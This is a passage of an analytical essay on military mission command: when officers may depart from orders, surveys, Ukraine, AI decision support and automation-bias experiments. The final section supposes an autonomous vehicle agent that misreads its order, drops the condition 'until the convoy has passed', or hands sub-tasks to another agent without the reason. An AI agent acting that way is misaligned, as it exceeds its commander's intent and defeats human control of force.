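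A fair inquiry would reconstruct the decision as it looked to the officer when he made it. It would ask:

- What did he know, and what else could he have found out in the time he had?
- What had changed since he received the order, or since his superior last refused him?
- What did he think his superior wanted, and what in the order supported that?
- Whom could he have asked, and what would he have lost by waiting for an answer?
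- Who was relying on him to stay, and what did he do about them?
- When did he report, to whom, and what did he leave out?
- If his superior told him to stop, did he?

Rockwood does worst on the second question, because he had learned nothing new about the penitentiary since Bragg turned him down. The inquiry into Sponeck would need the signal logs, because much depends on whether he could have received Manstein's answer.

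The investigators should write down their answers before they learn how the action ended. If the battle is famous they will already know, but they can at least ask what they would have said if it had gone the other way. If the action failed, they may also notice a warning that the officer missed, and they then need to check that he could have seen it at the time.

The superior whose order the officer departed from should give evidence, but someone else should reach the verdict. Rockwood's commander, Meade, sent the charges against him to trial after Rockwood had accused the command of ignoring human rights abuses. One of the appeal judges thought the defence should have been able to question Meade about his motives, though the judge agreed that any reasonable commander would have brought the charges.

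An army should put most of the same questions to officers who kept to their orders while a battle went wrong around them. Keeping to orders is also a decision, as it was when Grouchy heard the guns at Waterloo and went on to Wavre.

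## Why subordinates often hold back

An officer who expects an inquiry if he departs from his orders, but not if he follows them, has good reason to stay on Hill 101. American generals have complained publicly that their army encourages this caution, even though its doctrine requires initiative.

### General Milley's "disciplined disobedience"

Milley gave his Hill 101 example on 4 May 2017, at an event in Washington run by the Atlantic Council, a think tank. He expected a war against a strong enemy to scatter units and cut many of them off from headquarters. Junior leaders would then need to know when to disobey a specific task to achieve its purpose, which he called "disciplined disobedience". *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says* (Lopez, 2017) reports that Milley thought the Army was instead micromanaging its officers and specifying everything they had to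 do.

*Three Things the Army Chief of Staff Wants You to Know* (Barno and Bensahel, 2017) quotes the chief's warning that no "magic pill" would change officers' habit of holding back once the fighting began. They would have to practise independence every day, even on administrative tasks. An earlier Army chief had endorsed "selective disobedience" in the late 1970s, so the problem had outlasted at least one previous attempt to fix it.

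Milley said the officer shouldn't have to call back before going to Hill 102, whereas under the Army's later manual (2019) he should try to call if he has time.

Critics worried more about what would happen to officers whose initiative failed. Milley said a subordinate who achieved the purpose should get a medal, but "If they fail, you fire them." Breaking Defense's *Let Leaders Off The Electronic Leash* called this a mixed message. When pressed, Milley said he wanted to encourage the freedom to fail, but that losing a major battle was different from failing at something less important. A scholar at the Army War College asked whether the Army would stand by an officer who lost contact, used his initiative and caused heavy casualties. The scholar thought the Army was still grappling with that question.

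Some invented numbers illustrate how strongly Milley's rule could discourage initiative. In the earlier bridge example, seizing the bridge without asking was better than staying put if the officer was at least 56 per cent sure that it served the intent. Suppose the officer personally values success at 1, dismissal after a failure at −5, and staying at the crossroads at 0. Seizing the bridge is then better for him only if he is at least 83 per cent sure. If he is 70 per cent sure and can't reach his commander, he will stay put when his army would want him to go. The Army could bring his threshold back to 56 per cent by cutting the penalty for failure to 1.25, or by adding a penalty of 3 whenever he stayed put and seizing the bridge would have succeeded.

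In 2019 General Stephen Townsend, who ran the U.S. Army's Training and Doctrine Command, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". According to the Army's report of his remarks, senior leaders partly blamed mandatory training, which had taken away junior leaders' opportunities to lead. Townsend hoped the new manual would help by making the doctrine clearer.

Ryan Orsini, an Army officer, welcomed the manual but doubted that it would be enough. In The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads*, he separates trust within a unit from trust in the Army as an institution. A company commander may trust his battalion commander and still doubt that the Army will let them work this way. Orsini argues that this doubt grows when a chief of staff condemns micromanagement but detailed tasks keep arriving. That is plausible, though the research he cites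 on institutional trust is about society in general, not armies.

### What soldiers say in surveys

The Army's own survey gives a more favourable picture than its generals do. Riley, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2016), in *2015 Center for Army Leadership Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL)*, report the answers of 20,015 uniformed leaders, from sergeants to colonels, in late 2015:

| Survey item | Favourable answers |
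|---|---|
| Subordinates can decide how best to do their duties | 76% |
| Subordinates may learn from honest mistakes | 75% |
| Immediate superior is effective at the principles of mission command | 71–78% |
| Immediate superior involves the subordinate in decisions or planning | 56% |
| Senior leaders encourage different points of view (active-duty junior sergeants only) | 51% |

The first result is mostly about choosing a method. An officer can be free to pick his own route up Hill 101 and still expect trouble if he goes to Hill 102 instead. The survey results therefore don't contradict Milley, who was talking about disobeying a specific task.

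People of higher rank also tended to give more favourable answers, so the junior leaders most likely to find an order overtaken by events are less likely to feel that their seniors want to hear another view. Only about a third of leaders who received performance counselling said it covered how well they practised mission command. Many officers may therefore never learn from their superior whether they are using too much initiative or too little.

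The U.S. Army's *Survey suggests Army focus on improving leader development* reports that in another round of the same survey, about a quarter of leaders thought their unit held honest mistakes against them, and nearly a third saw a "zero-defect mentality". These figures fit the 2015 results fairly well. Most leaders felt safe to make an honest mistake, but a large minority did not.

In a survey described in Army Times' *The Army doesn't know why junior officers are leaving* (2023), junior officers leaving the Army cited "lack of autonomy/control" more than any other reason. Their answers can't show how common the problem is, since contented officers are more likely to stay. From the Green Notebook's *Leaders, Cultivate Your Initiative Environment* (2024) blames a "no-fail" culture, in which leaders feel they can't let subordinates risk mistakes because the leaders have their own mission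 to accomplish.

A more useful survey would ask officers whether they had changed an assigned task without permission in the past year, and how their superior had reacted. It would also ask whether they had kept to a task they knew was pointless, and why.

### When superior and subordinate expect different things

A commander who sincerely wants initiative may still not get it. Samuels (2012), in *Understanding Command Approaches*, classifies ways of commanding by three questions:

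- Does the commander act as if he knows more about the situation than his subordinates, or less?
- Do the subordinates use their initiative, or do exactly what he tells them?
- Does the commander intervene when their actions depart from what he wants?

Each question has two answers, which gives eight approaches. Under mission command, the commander acts as if he knows less, his subordinates use their initiative, and he doesn't intervene. Samuels calls the exact opposite approach "logistic control", because the commander moves his subordinates around like boxes.

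The commander's behaviour settles the first and third questions, but the subordinate's behaviour settles the second. Together they can end up with an approach that neither of them chose:

| Superior | Subordinate | Samuels's name for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as if he knows less and doesn't intervene | Uses initiative | Mission command |
| Acts as if he knows less and doesn't intervene | Waits for instructions | Detached control |
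| Acts as if he knows more and intervenes | Uses initiative | Directive control |
| Acts as if he knows more and intervenes | Waits for instructions | Logistic control |

Suppose the commander at Hill 101 believes he has delegated the decision, but the officer believes he must wait for new orders. The commander assumes the officer has gone to Hill 102, the officer stays on the empty hill, and nobody attacks the enemy. Samuels suspects that modern Western armies often practise detached control unintentionally, though he offers no data on how often.

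Directive control can work well if the commander and subordinate both expect it. German commanders often went to the decisive point and took charge there, while their subordinates used their initiative elsewhere. But it works badly if the subordinate doesn't expect it. For example, if he sets out for Hill 102 and headquarters calls him back, he asks first the next time. After a few such experiences he may stop suggesting anything, and the two have then slipped into logistic control.

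Officers also change superiors often and can't always tell what a new one wants. A War College scholar told Breaking Defense that he had seen four-star generals at both extremes, strict and tolerant, and he attributed the difference largely to personality. An officer who is unsure may sensibly assume that his new commander is strict, because he may lose his job if he wrongly assumes tolerance, whereas wrongly assuming strictness disappoints a commander who wanted more initiative.

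A commander can also intervene too little. At Gallipoli in April 1915, General Sir Ian Hamilton felt unable to intervene when a subordinate's landings went wrong. Samuels calls this "umpiring", in which the commander knows more than his subordinates but leaves them to fail.

### Watching the fight from headquarters

Live video makes it easy for a general to believe he knows more than the officer on the ground. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American headquarters could track units by satellite, watch them from drones and talk to them by radio. A War College scholar recalled four-star generals who watched a platoon on drone video and asked for its radio frequency.

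A screen leaves out much of what a commander needs to know. Roger McDermott points out in *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem* (Modern War Institute) that an icon may show where a company is, but not whether its leader has slept in two days or whether its platoons have lost their best sergeants.

McDermott finds an earlier example of the problem in the memoir of Aleksandr Svechin, who commanded a Russian regiment in 1915. Headquarters ordered Svechin to stay forward and protect a neighbouring corps, but by the time the order arrived the situation had changed and his regiment had been withdrawing for hours. His division reprimanded him anyway. When Svechin confronted the division commander, he found that the commander approved of his actions. The headquarters had written the reprimand largely to protect itself in its dealings with another formation.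 Svechin learned this only because he asked, and a more timid officer might have decided to wait for orders next time.

*Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations*, an article for the Australian Army by a British researcher who periodically observed Ukrainian forces over three years, explains why generals find it hard to watch without intervening. On training grounds fitted with sensors, instructors can see everything, including the mistakes that even very good units make, which they use to teach afterwards. A headquarters with drone video now has a similar view of a real battle, but its commander can correct each mistake by radio as it happens.

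Senior officers often have more experience with small battles than with large operations, so directing a company can be comforting under pressure. They may also want to save soldiers they see heading into danger. Because these motives are understandable, the habit of directing small units is harder to break than if it came only from vanity.

### Close control and initiative in Ukraine

At the start of the full-scale war in 2022, Ukraine's military leaders relied heavily on local initiative, giving small units and junior officers extensive authority to make their own decisions. In *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield*, Bondar (2025) describes a front of more than 1,000 kilometres on which central orders alone could not contain rapid Russian advances.

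Drones later made close control much easier. A Ukrainian battalion typically keeps six drones in the air, and four of them watch the front line, including the battalion's own troops. According to *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations*, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, then the commander-in-chief, often contacted battalion and company commanders directly in sectors he thought important. Units began to wait for instructions and lost momentum. The headquarters between Syrskyi and those units no longer understood what he wanted and became passive, then struggled to regain control when his attention moved elsewhere.

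Weak organisation made this worse. The Kyiv Independent's *New Commander-in-Chief Drapatyi faces a manpower mess of Syrskyi's making* criticises Syrskyi for micromanagement and for removing brigade commanders over any perceived mistake. Another Kyiv Independent article explains that Ukraine often had no properly responsible commander between a brigade and the General Staff. Temporary headquarters ran each sector, and their commanders changed at short notice, so generals ended up giving orders about a single position or platoon.

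Fear of punishment also led some commanders to send false reports. They claimed to hold positions where they no longer had any infantry, because admitting the loss could bring an impossible order to retake the ground, or even prosecution. Any orders headquarters based on these reports were more likely to be wrong. An officer who lies about his position also can't openly explain why he left it, so he can't make the prompt report that both the American and German rules require.

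By July 2026 Mykhailo Drapatyi had replaced Syrskyi, but this doesn't prove that critics of micromanagement had prevailed. Meduza's *Why Ukraine's military shake-up is really a fight over how to win* (2026) quotes a source who also linked Syrskyi's unpopularity to forced mobilisation, reliance on infantry assaults and abuses in the assault regiments.

Russian control can be even closer. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, describes groups of two to five Russian soldiers creeping towards Ukrainian positions under thermal sheeting. Each man wears a radio around his neck, and a command post watches the group by drone and tells it where to go. This lets poorly trained men infiltrate a defended line, and Russian attacks have become better at causing casualties. But Russia often fails to exploit the openings it creates. Watling blames poor infantry support,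 too little training and a disregard for soldiers' lives, so close control is probably not the only cause.

Such methods also depend on a working link. CEPA's *Sound of Silence*, an article on Russian communications failures, describes a fight near Huliaipole in which as many as 15 Russians died, and recommends mission command for small units that lose contact. But units have lost contact less often than Milley expected. The British researcher found that networks could keep working even against capable jamming. The argument for initiative in Ukraine therefore depends less on units being cut off than on how few units a distant headquarters can direct well.

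The same technology can help junior officers act without asking. In February 2024 the researcher visited a Ukrainian company command post where six people could watch the battle in real time and draw on neighbouring units' drone feeds. They could fit their decisions to what was happening on their flanks without consulting a higher headquarters. A company commander who can see his neighbour's troops can leave his position with much less risk of disrupting coordination with other units.

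A subordinate who departs from orders still has to coordinate with neighbouring units. Near Pokrovsk in January 2025, a Ukrainian battalion planned to strike a series of targets over two hours, but the operation took eight. The battalion had arranged for its own jammers not to block its drones, but its neighbours had not, and it was hard to find out whose equipment was responsible. Passing every such problem to a higher headquarters would not have solved this, because so many units jam and change frequency that headquarters become overloaded. Companies that coordinated jamming directly with their neighbours had far fewer of these accidents.

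### The case for tighter control

Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, object to treating delegation as the default. They think a decision should go to whoever understands the situation best and can still act in time, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. They argue that good judgement is rare, that most officers are neither brilliant nor foolish, and that technology can let an exceptional commander influence more of the battle. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't show that the ablest officer is usually the most senior one. Even a brilliant general can watch only a few companies at once, and the others may be waiting for him to decide.

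The argument for central control is stronger where the important knowledge is at the top. A battery with few shells can't support every company that asks, so the officer who controls it has to compare their requests and decide whether a target is worth revealing the guns' position. Senior commanders can also be better placed to judge political risk. In Iraq and Afghanistan, they imposed strict rules on the use of force because civilian deaths could inspire more insurgents and weaken support at home, effects that a lieutenant in a firefight is badly placed to judge.

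Poor training is another good reason for close control, at least temporarily. Samuels finds it entirely understandable that armies whose subordinates are untrained, poorly motivated or politically unreliable choose something other than mission command. The danger is that close control becomes permanent.

Some operations also need exact timing. The more successful Ukrainian assault units that Watling studied divide an attack into about seven phases over five to ten days. They find the enemy's supporting weapons, cut off supplies, wear down enemy positions and pin the defenders in place before the infantry move. Jamming protects the assault from enemy drones but also interferes with friendly ones, so someone has to decide when jamming has priority and when friendly drones do. If a platoon attacks early, its own side's jamming may have grounded the drones it was counting on.

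Two commanders who use this method told Watling that they lost about 5 per cent of their force in successful attacks in good terrain and 10 per cent in bad, compared with up to 50 per cent in failed attacks without it. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because it compares successful attacks with failed ones and because units able to follow the method are probably better trained. It is still plausible that careful sequencing saves lives.

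Ukrainian commanders plan attacks that need exact timing from battalion level, where they are close enough to know the ground and the troops, so a general doesn't need to direct platoons. Detailed planning and rehearsal have worked better in Ukraine than constant direction from headquarters, but units have to delay when conditions change and find it hard to exploit a success beyond the planned objective.

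A headquarters can sometimes use what it sees without taking over. Suppose a company breaks through and keeps advancing, while enemy artillery knocks out some of the jammers protecting it from drones. The company can't see where its protection now ends, but a higher headquarters with a survey of radio signals can. The headquarters should tell the company commander where the protection ends and that his losses will rise sharply beyond that point. Unless he has orders to stop there, he can then decide whether the ground ahead is worth the losses.

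## AI advice to commanders and subordinates

A decision support system is software that gathers information, makes predictions or recommends actions, but leaves the decision to a person. Armies now use such systems to find targets, keep track of their own units and draft plans. The systems have mostly gone to large headquarters, but some are starting to reach company commanders.

An officer can ignore an AI's recommendation without deviating from his orders, because a recommendation is not an order. If he follows one that conflicts with his orders, he is deviating and needs the same justification as if the idea had been his own.

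### What the systems do

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried out in 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, list six things that such systems do:

- They take in sensor reports, images, unit locations, supply data and orders, and link them in one store that they keep up to date.
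- They produce information to suit each user's job. An artillery officer at a corps headquarters might get a list of likely threats and the units best placed to attack them.
- They let users build their own displays and change the order of the steps in their work.
- They automate steps that follow a decision, such as writing and sending orders.
- They share what they hold with other authorised users.
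- They pass data straight to older systems, such as the one that controls the Army's artillery.

The first test of Maven did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps relied on it for targeting. Twenty people could do work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though this doesn't show that they chose better targets. By early 2026 every American combatant command, the top level of operational headquarters, had licences for it. In the war against Iran that year, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes, according to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

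The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to serve units at every level. The U.S. Army's *‘It’s about lethal formations’* describes it as a single system that joins software, data and communications, and artillery crews used it in an exercise in September 2025. A photograph in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* shows an infantry company commander using an NGC2 device to coordinate with her unit in July 2026. AI had barely reached that level the year before, when Heininger (2025) wrote in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, "There are no algorithms in foxholes – yet."

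Software that drafts orders could make the German counterfactual test harder to apply. An officer applying the test asks whether his superior would have given the same order if the superior had known the facts, which assumes that the superior thought about the order. If a program wrote it and the superior approved it in a few seconds, there may be little reasoning to reconstruct. The officer has more evidence of his superior's reasoning if the superior still writes the intent himself, as Slim did in Burma.

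The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't help with such questions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it doesn't cover software that only analyses intelligence or ranks courses of action.

### What changes for the subordinate

Headquarters can now see more of the battle, so the officer at the front loses some of the advantage that justified leaving decisions to him. But headquarters often sees its own side less well than it thinks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that American forces share their units' locations almost instantly, but not mundane facts such as how much ammunition each unit has left. Units send regular supply reports, but these have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. A brigade commander may see on his screen that a company is close enough to counterattack, but not know that it has almost run out of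 anti-tank missiles.

Staffs can also reply faster, which strengthens the case for asking first. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes a U.S. Air Force trial in which software took less than a minute to produce plans that took people about 19 minutes. With a similar time saving, an officer who asks about an undefended bridge would be more likely to get an answer while the bridge is still open. But the commander still has to read and consider the plan, and a machine can't shorten that step nearly as much.

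Faster replanning could also make deviations less harmful. American planners take 72 hours to prepare a day's air missions, and one late change can disrupt the aircraft, tankers and escorts assigned to many other missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose software that would trace these effects and offer planners options, much as delivery companies' software does when an urgent parcel arrives. A similar tool could help a brigade rearrange its other units after one company leaves its position, as long as the company reports that it has left.

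Agreement between headquarters and the front is weaker evidence if both rely on the same model. Suppose an officer thinks a ridge is equally likely to be empty or occupied. His software, which is right 90 per cent of the time in either case, classifies it as empty, so he should be 90 per cent sure. If headquarters gets the same answer from an equally accurate tool whose mistakes are unrelated, he can be almost 99 per cent sure. If headquarters runs the same model on the same images, he should still be only 90 per cent sure, although the reply will feel like confirmation.

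The U.S. Army is moving towards more data sharing. In June 2026, DVIDS, the American military's media service, reported that the Army had settled on a common data layer for NGC2, which two divisions would soon begin to use. Units can share data without sharing an AI model, and neighbouring units that see the same map are less likely to surprise each other. But a false report in the shared data can mislead a company and its brigade at the same time. An officer who asks for confirmation should therefore also ask what information it is based on.

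Finally, the software may keep a record of the advice an officer rejected. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) calls for the Army to collect data on how leaders decide, so that it can improve its algorithms. The aim is sensible, but an officer may reasonably wonder who else will read the data. If he leaves his post against a recommendation and fails, an inquiry will have a time-stamped record of the software's advice to stay. In the earlier example, an officer who feared dismissal needed to be 83 per cent sure before acting was worth the risk to him. If the record raised the penalty for failure from 5 to 8, he would need to be 89 per cent sure.

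The same record can push an officer the other way, because if the software recommends leaving and he stays, he has to explain why he stayed. The record can also protect him by preserving what he knew at the time, which investigators otherwise have to reconstruct from memory. To be fair to him, it would have to include the recommendations that officers accepted, even the bad ones, and a short reason for each rejection. Otherwise investigators will see only the cases in which someone overruled the software.

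### Will AI centralise command?

Some officers expect AI to lead senior commanders to take over decisions from their subordinates. A U.S. Army reading list on mission command summarises several of their papers. Captain Stephanie Albanese warns that senior commanders will have the same information as their subordinates, and that armed forces may then sacrifice mission command "on the altar of speed and efficiency". Major Salvatore Corrado thinks senior commanders watching the data will feel compelled to step in when a subordinate does something even slightly unexpected.

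An army can choose who makes decisions, whatever information its technology provides. In Ukraine, company commanders as well as generals have used drone video. Senior officers also have a good reason to leave decisions to their subordinates, though they may not do so. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer. A senior commander who used it might lack the background to notice what it had missed or made up.

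Matei and Reed think AI could reduce the temptation because it can send each level only the information it needs. But someone has to decide what a subordinate needs. A filter might leave out the neighbouring battalion's plan because it has no bearing on a company's present task. The company commander would then lack what he needs to judge whether abandoning that task would do harm.

Theo Lipsky, a U.S. Army captain who teaches at West Point, worries about a different kind of centralisation. Writing for the Modern War Institute, he argues that if leaders at every level consult the same model, the army has in effect given them all the same coach. The army then loses the variety of judgement that mission command is supposed to draw on, even though nobody at the top has taken over their decisions. Lipsky takes his idea of battle from Leo Tolstoy, who served as an artillery officer in the siege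 of Sevastopol. Tolstoy thought that countless small causes decide battles, and that commanders at a distance only imagine they understand them. A sergeant may see one of those causes even when it is missing from the model's data.

Lipsky concedes that human commanders make the same mistakes as machines, and that a universal coach might be no worse than a universal compass if it didn't make things up. One could add that officers who attended the same schools and read the same manuals already share many blind spots. Models will invent fewer facts as they improve, which weakens his argument, but even an excellent model can't use information that no sensor picked up and nobody typed in. His worry therefore depends mostly on whether a lieutenant will trust the model over what he can see himself.

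The opposite view is that AI will equip small units to decide alone. Jensen and Kwon imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose commander studies live data from drones and satellites, spots the ground that protects his flank and sends a platoon to hold it. Software suggests where to fight, and the platoon leaders refine its suggestions. With this equipment, a company commander has something like a small staff. He could check in a minute whether he has enough fuel to reach another position and who is relying on him to stay where he is.

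Critics can answer that better tools help little if their users understand the situation differently. Richard Farnell, another Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that teams can reach incompatible conclusions from identical data because they start from different assumptions and answer to different people. If ten companies each act within a minute on their own reading, they may get in each other's way faster than any headquarters can sort out. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* adds that as confidence in AI grows, junior leaders who are short of time will tend to follow its recommendations without scrutiny. In that case, a company acting without its headquarters would not really be deciding for itself.

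The evidence so far slightly favours the view that decisions will move upward, since Maven spread first among large headquarters. But the Army may have started there only because they had the staff and the data. An army that wants decisions to move downward has to specify in advance which ones a company commander may take on his own, and give him software that still works when he loses contact.

### Experiments with AI advice

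Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people, partly because the batteries' automated identification system made errors and crews habitually relied on the automatic settings. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their system's correct identification of it as civilian.

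*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on AI advice in a military setting. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten more aircraft in seven or ten seconds each, with some identifying features hidden. After most of their answers, they received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had finished testing and training.

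People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time after receiving AI advice. The figure was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people become overconfident in AI when they know a little about it, and recognise its limits as they learn more.

The pattern is plausible, but it shows how much people relied on the advice, not how often relying on it was a mistake. The participants got only about half of the practice questions right, no better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

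Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. With the easier aircraft, where participants could check the advice against what they saw, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. In only the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

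The study reports similar rates of algorithm aversion in both groups, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures are doubtful because the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The count probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, the figures are weak evidence of distrust of AI.

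The difference in automation bias is more believable, though its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI training may have helped, but don't claim to have proved it. The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice questions right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and people who can recognise an aircraft need advice less. The statistical adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this problem, but five questions are a rough measure of skill. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

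Officers in the field may defer to AI advice more than the cadets did, even when it is wrong. The experiment's advice was wrong half the time, while an army would deploy only software that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies.

In the summer of 2025 the U.S. Air Force tested software that seven teams had built to recommend the best weapon for each target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with similar accuracy. 70 per cent of one program's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90 per cent.

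A later trial with American, Canadian and British operators required whole plans, such as a route for a bomber with the refuelling and protection it would need. The best software produced viable plans 97 per cent of the time, while people working without it did so 48 per cent of the time and took far longer. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, told Henley that some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and made a good starting point. The organisers saw no made-up facts in the output. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

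The gap between 97 and 48 per cent is large, but it is between the best software and typical human performance. The official account omits how many plans the people made and who judged them. People also had to add the weather by hand, because the simulation couldn't include it properly.

These plans depended heavily on things a computer can calculate, such as fuel, distance and time. An officer who is thinking of leaving his orders also has to predict what the enemy will do next and what his commander would want. Probasco and colleagues argue that such predictions deserve more suspicion, because human behaviour follows no physical laws and armies have little data on real combat. They add that few military models of anything other than physics have ever been adequately validated. An officer can therefore rely on good software to calculate whether he can reach a ridge in twenty minutes, but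 should be more careful when it predicts that the enemy won't be there.

Participants in these experiments had no orders to depart from, so the results can't show whether AI makes officers deviate too often or too rarely. Armies could learn more from exercises that Lipsky proposes, in which officers get deliberately faulty models and earn marks for noticing when what's on the screen doesn't match the ground. George Marshall did something similar between the world wars, when he gave students at the U.S. Army's Infantry School bad maps to prepare them for the confusion of combat. If some of the models' faults made a pointless order look sound, and others made a sound order look pointless, instructors could count how often officers wrongly obeyed and how often they wrongly deviated.

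### When the link is jammed

A company commander has orders from 6 a.m. to hold the eastern of two fords until noon. The brigade commander's intent is to keep enemy tanks off a road until a supply convoy has passed. At 9.20 jamming cuts the company off from the brigade. Half an hour later, a program running in the company commander's vehicle reports that the tanks are heading for the northern ford, four kilometres away, and recommends moving there.

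The U.S. Army has begun to prepare for jamming. Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) describes an exercise that tested the prototype, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), against it. But a program that keeps running when the link is jammed doesn't solve the officer's problem, because his commander, whose order he now has, may know less than he does about the tanks but more about the rest of the situation.

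The officer should first find out what the recommendation is based on. If it uses only the information the brigade had at 6 a.m., the brigade commander has already considered the same facts and chosen the eastern ford, and a computer's different recommendation doesn't entitle anyone to overrule him. If it uses video the company's own drones took at 9.45, the situation may have changed fundamentally, and the officer should watch the video himself.

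He also has to consider what information the program lacks. Its map of friendly units stopped updating at 9.20, so the northern ford may look undefended even though another company is already on its way there. The program may also have the wrong goal. If somebody set it up to intercept tanks, it will recommend the northern ford even after the convoy has passed and neither ford matters.

The program may display a confidence of, say, 85 per cent. The officer shouldn't treat that as the chance that it is right, because such software can be wrong with high confidence, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn. Suppose that before the report he thought there was a 30 per cent chance of the tanks going north. In past exercises, the program reported a move like this in 80 per cent of the cases when it was happening and in 20 per cent of the cases when it wasn't. The chance that the tanks are really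 going north is then

0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63 per cent.

Suppose moving gains the brigade 10 compared with staying if the tanks go north, and loses it 15 if they come east, because they would then find the ford open. Moving without warning subtracts another 2 in either case. He needs to be at least 68 per cent sure that the tanks are going north before he moves, so the program's report isn't quite enough.

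Sending a pair of scouts with binoculars would help him decide, but running the same model on the same video on a second computer wouldn't. If scouts are right nine times out of ten and they also report tanks going north, he can be 94 per cent sure that the tanks are going north, and he should move. If they report that the tanks are not going north, the chance falls to 16 per cent, and he should stay. Provided he still has time to move afterwards, sending the scouts and acting on their report is worth about 3.9 on this scale, compared with −1.2 for moving at once. If he has no time for scouts, he should stay at the eastern ford.

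While the scouts are out, he can send a messenger to the brigade and try to reach the neighbouring company, which may know who is covering the northern ford. If he does go, he could leave a platoon behind in case the scouts and the program are both wrong, since an enemy who jams a company's radio may also have sent a few vehicles north to draw it away.

The danger is different if the program agrees with the order. Suppose it recommends staying at the eastern ford, as ordered, while a sergeant on a hill can see the tanks driving north. The officer may feel that he has two authorities against one sergeant. But if the program is using the brigade's information from that morning, the order and the recommendation rest on the same four-hour-old evidence. Believing the program over the sergeant would be a clear case of automation bias.

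When the link returns, he should report what he did, which video the program used and whether its recommendation was right. Other companies may be running the same model, and the brigade can warn them if the model has mistaken a few decoys for a column of tanks.

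## AI systems as subordinates

At the two fords, the program gave advice and the company commander decided. Suppose the brigade commander instead sends an uncrewed vehicle with orders to keep enemy tanks off the road until the convoy has passed, and leaves it to work out how. The vehicle is then an AI agent, a system that chooses its own steps toward a goal. If jamming cuts the link and the tanks head for the northern ford, the vehicle has to decide whether to stay or go without asking anyone.

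An army could forbid its machines to leave an assigned task. Under that rule, a vehicle ordered to hold an eastern ford would stay there even if enemy tanks were crossing at a northern one. If the army instead allows the vehicle to leave its task, it needs some reason to expect that the vehicle will do so only when the commander would want it to.

### From a goal to sub-goals

*How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (Kott and Alberts, 2017) predicted that commanders would struggle to tell a machine what they wanted. People state their intent vaguely and leave many assumptions unspoken, and they would find the formality that machines required infuriating. Language models have removed much of this difficulty, because a commander can now give an order in ordinary words. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense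 Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles this way. But the commander's words are still vague, and the model now has to interpret them.

Davidovic describes how such an agent works. A language model takes in the goal and the situation and plans some steps. It uses tools, such as a database or a drone's camera, checks the results and repeats the cycle until it assesses that the goal has been achieved. An agent with the order "maintain air superiority over sector 7" might create sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptors. When a new radar track appears, it might reorder these sub-goals without waiting for a person.

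The commander's meaning can be lost at any of these steps. The agent at the ford might misread "keep tanks off the road" as "destroy tanks near the river" and chase a tank that is retreating. It might shorten the order in its memory, leave out "until the convoy has passed", and keep fighting for the road after it is no longer needed. If it hands part of the work to a second agent, it might pass on "watch the eastern ford" without the reason, leaving that agent in the same position as an officer who knows only that he must seize Hill 101.

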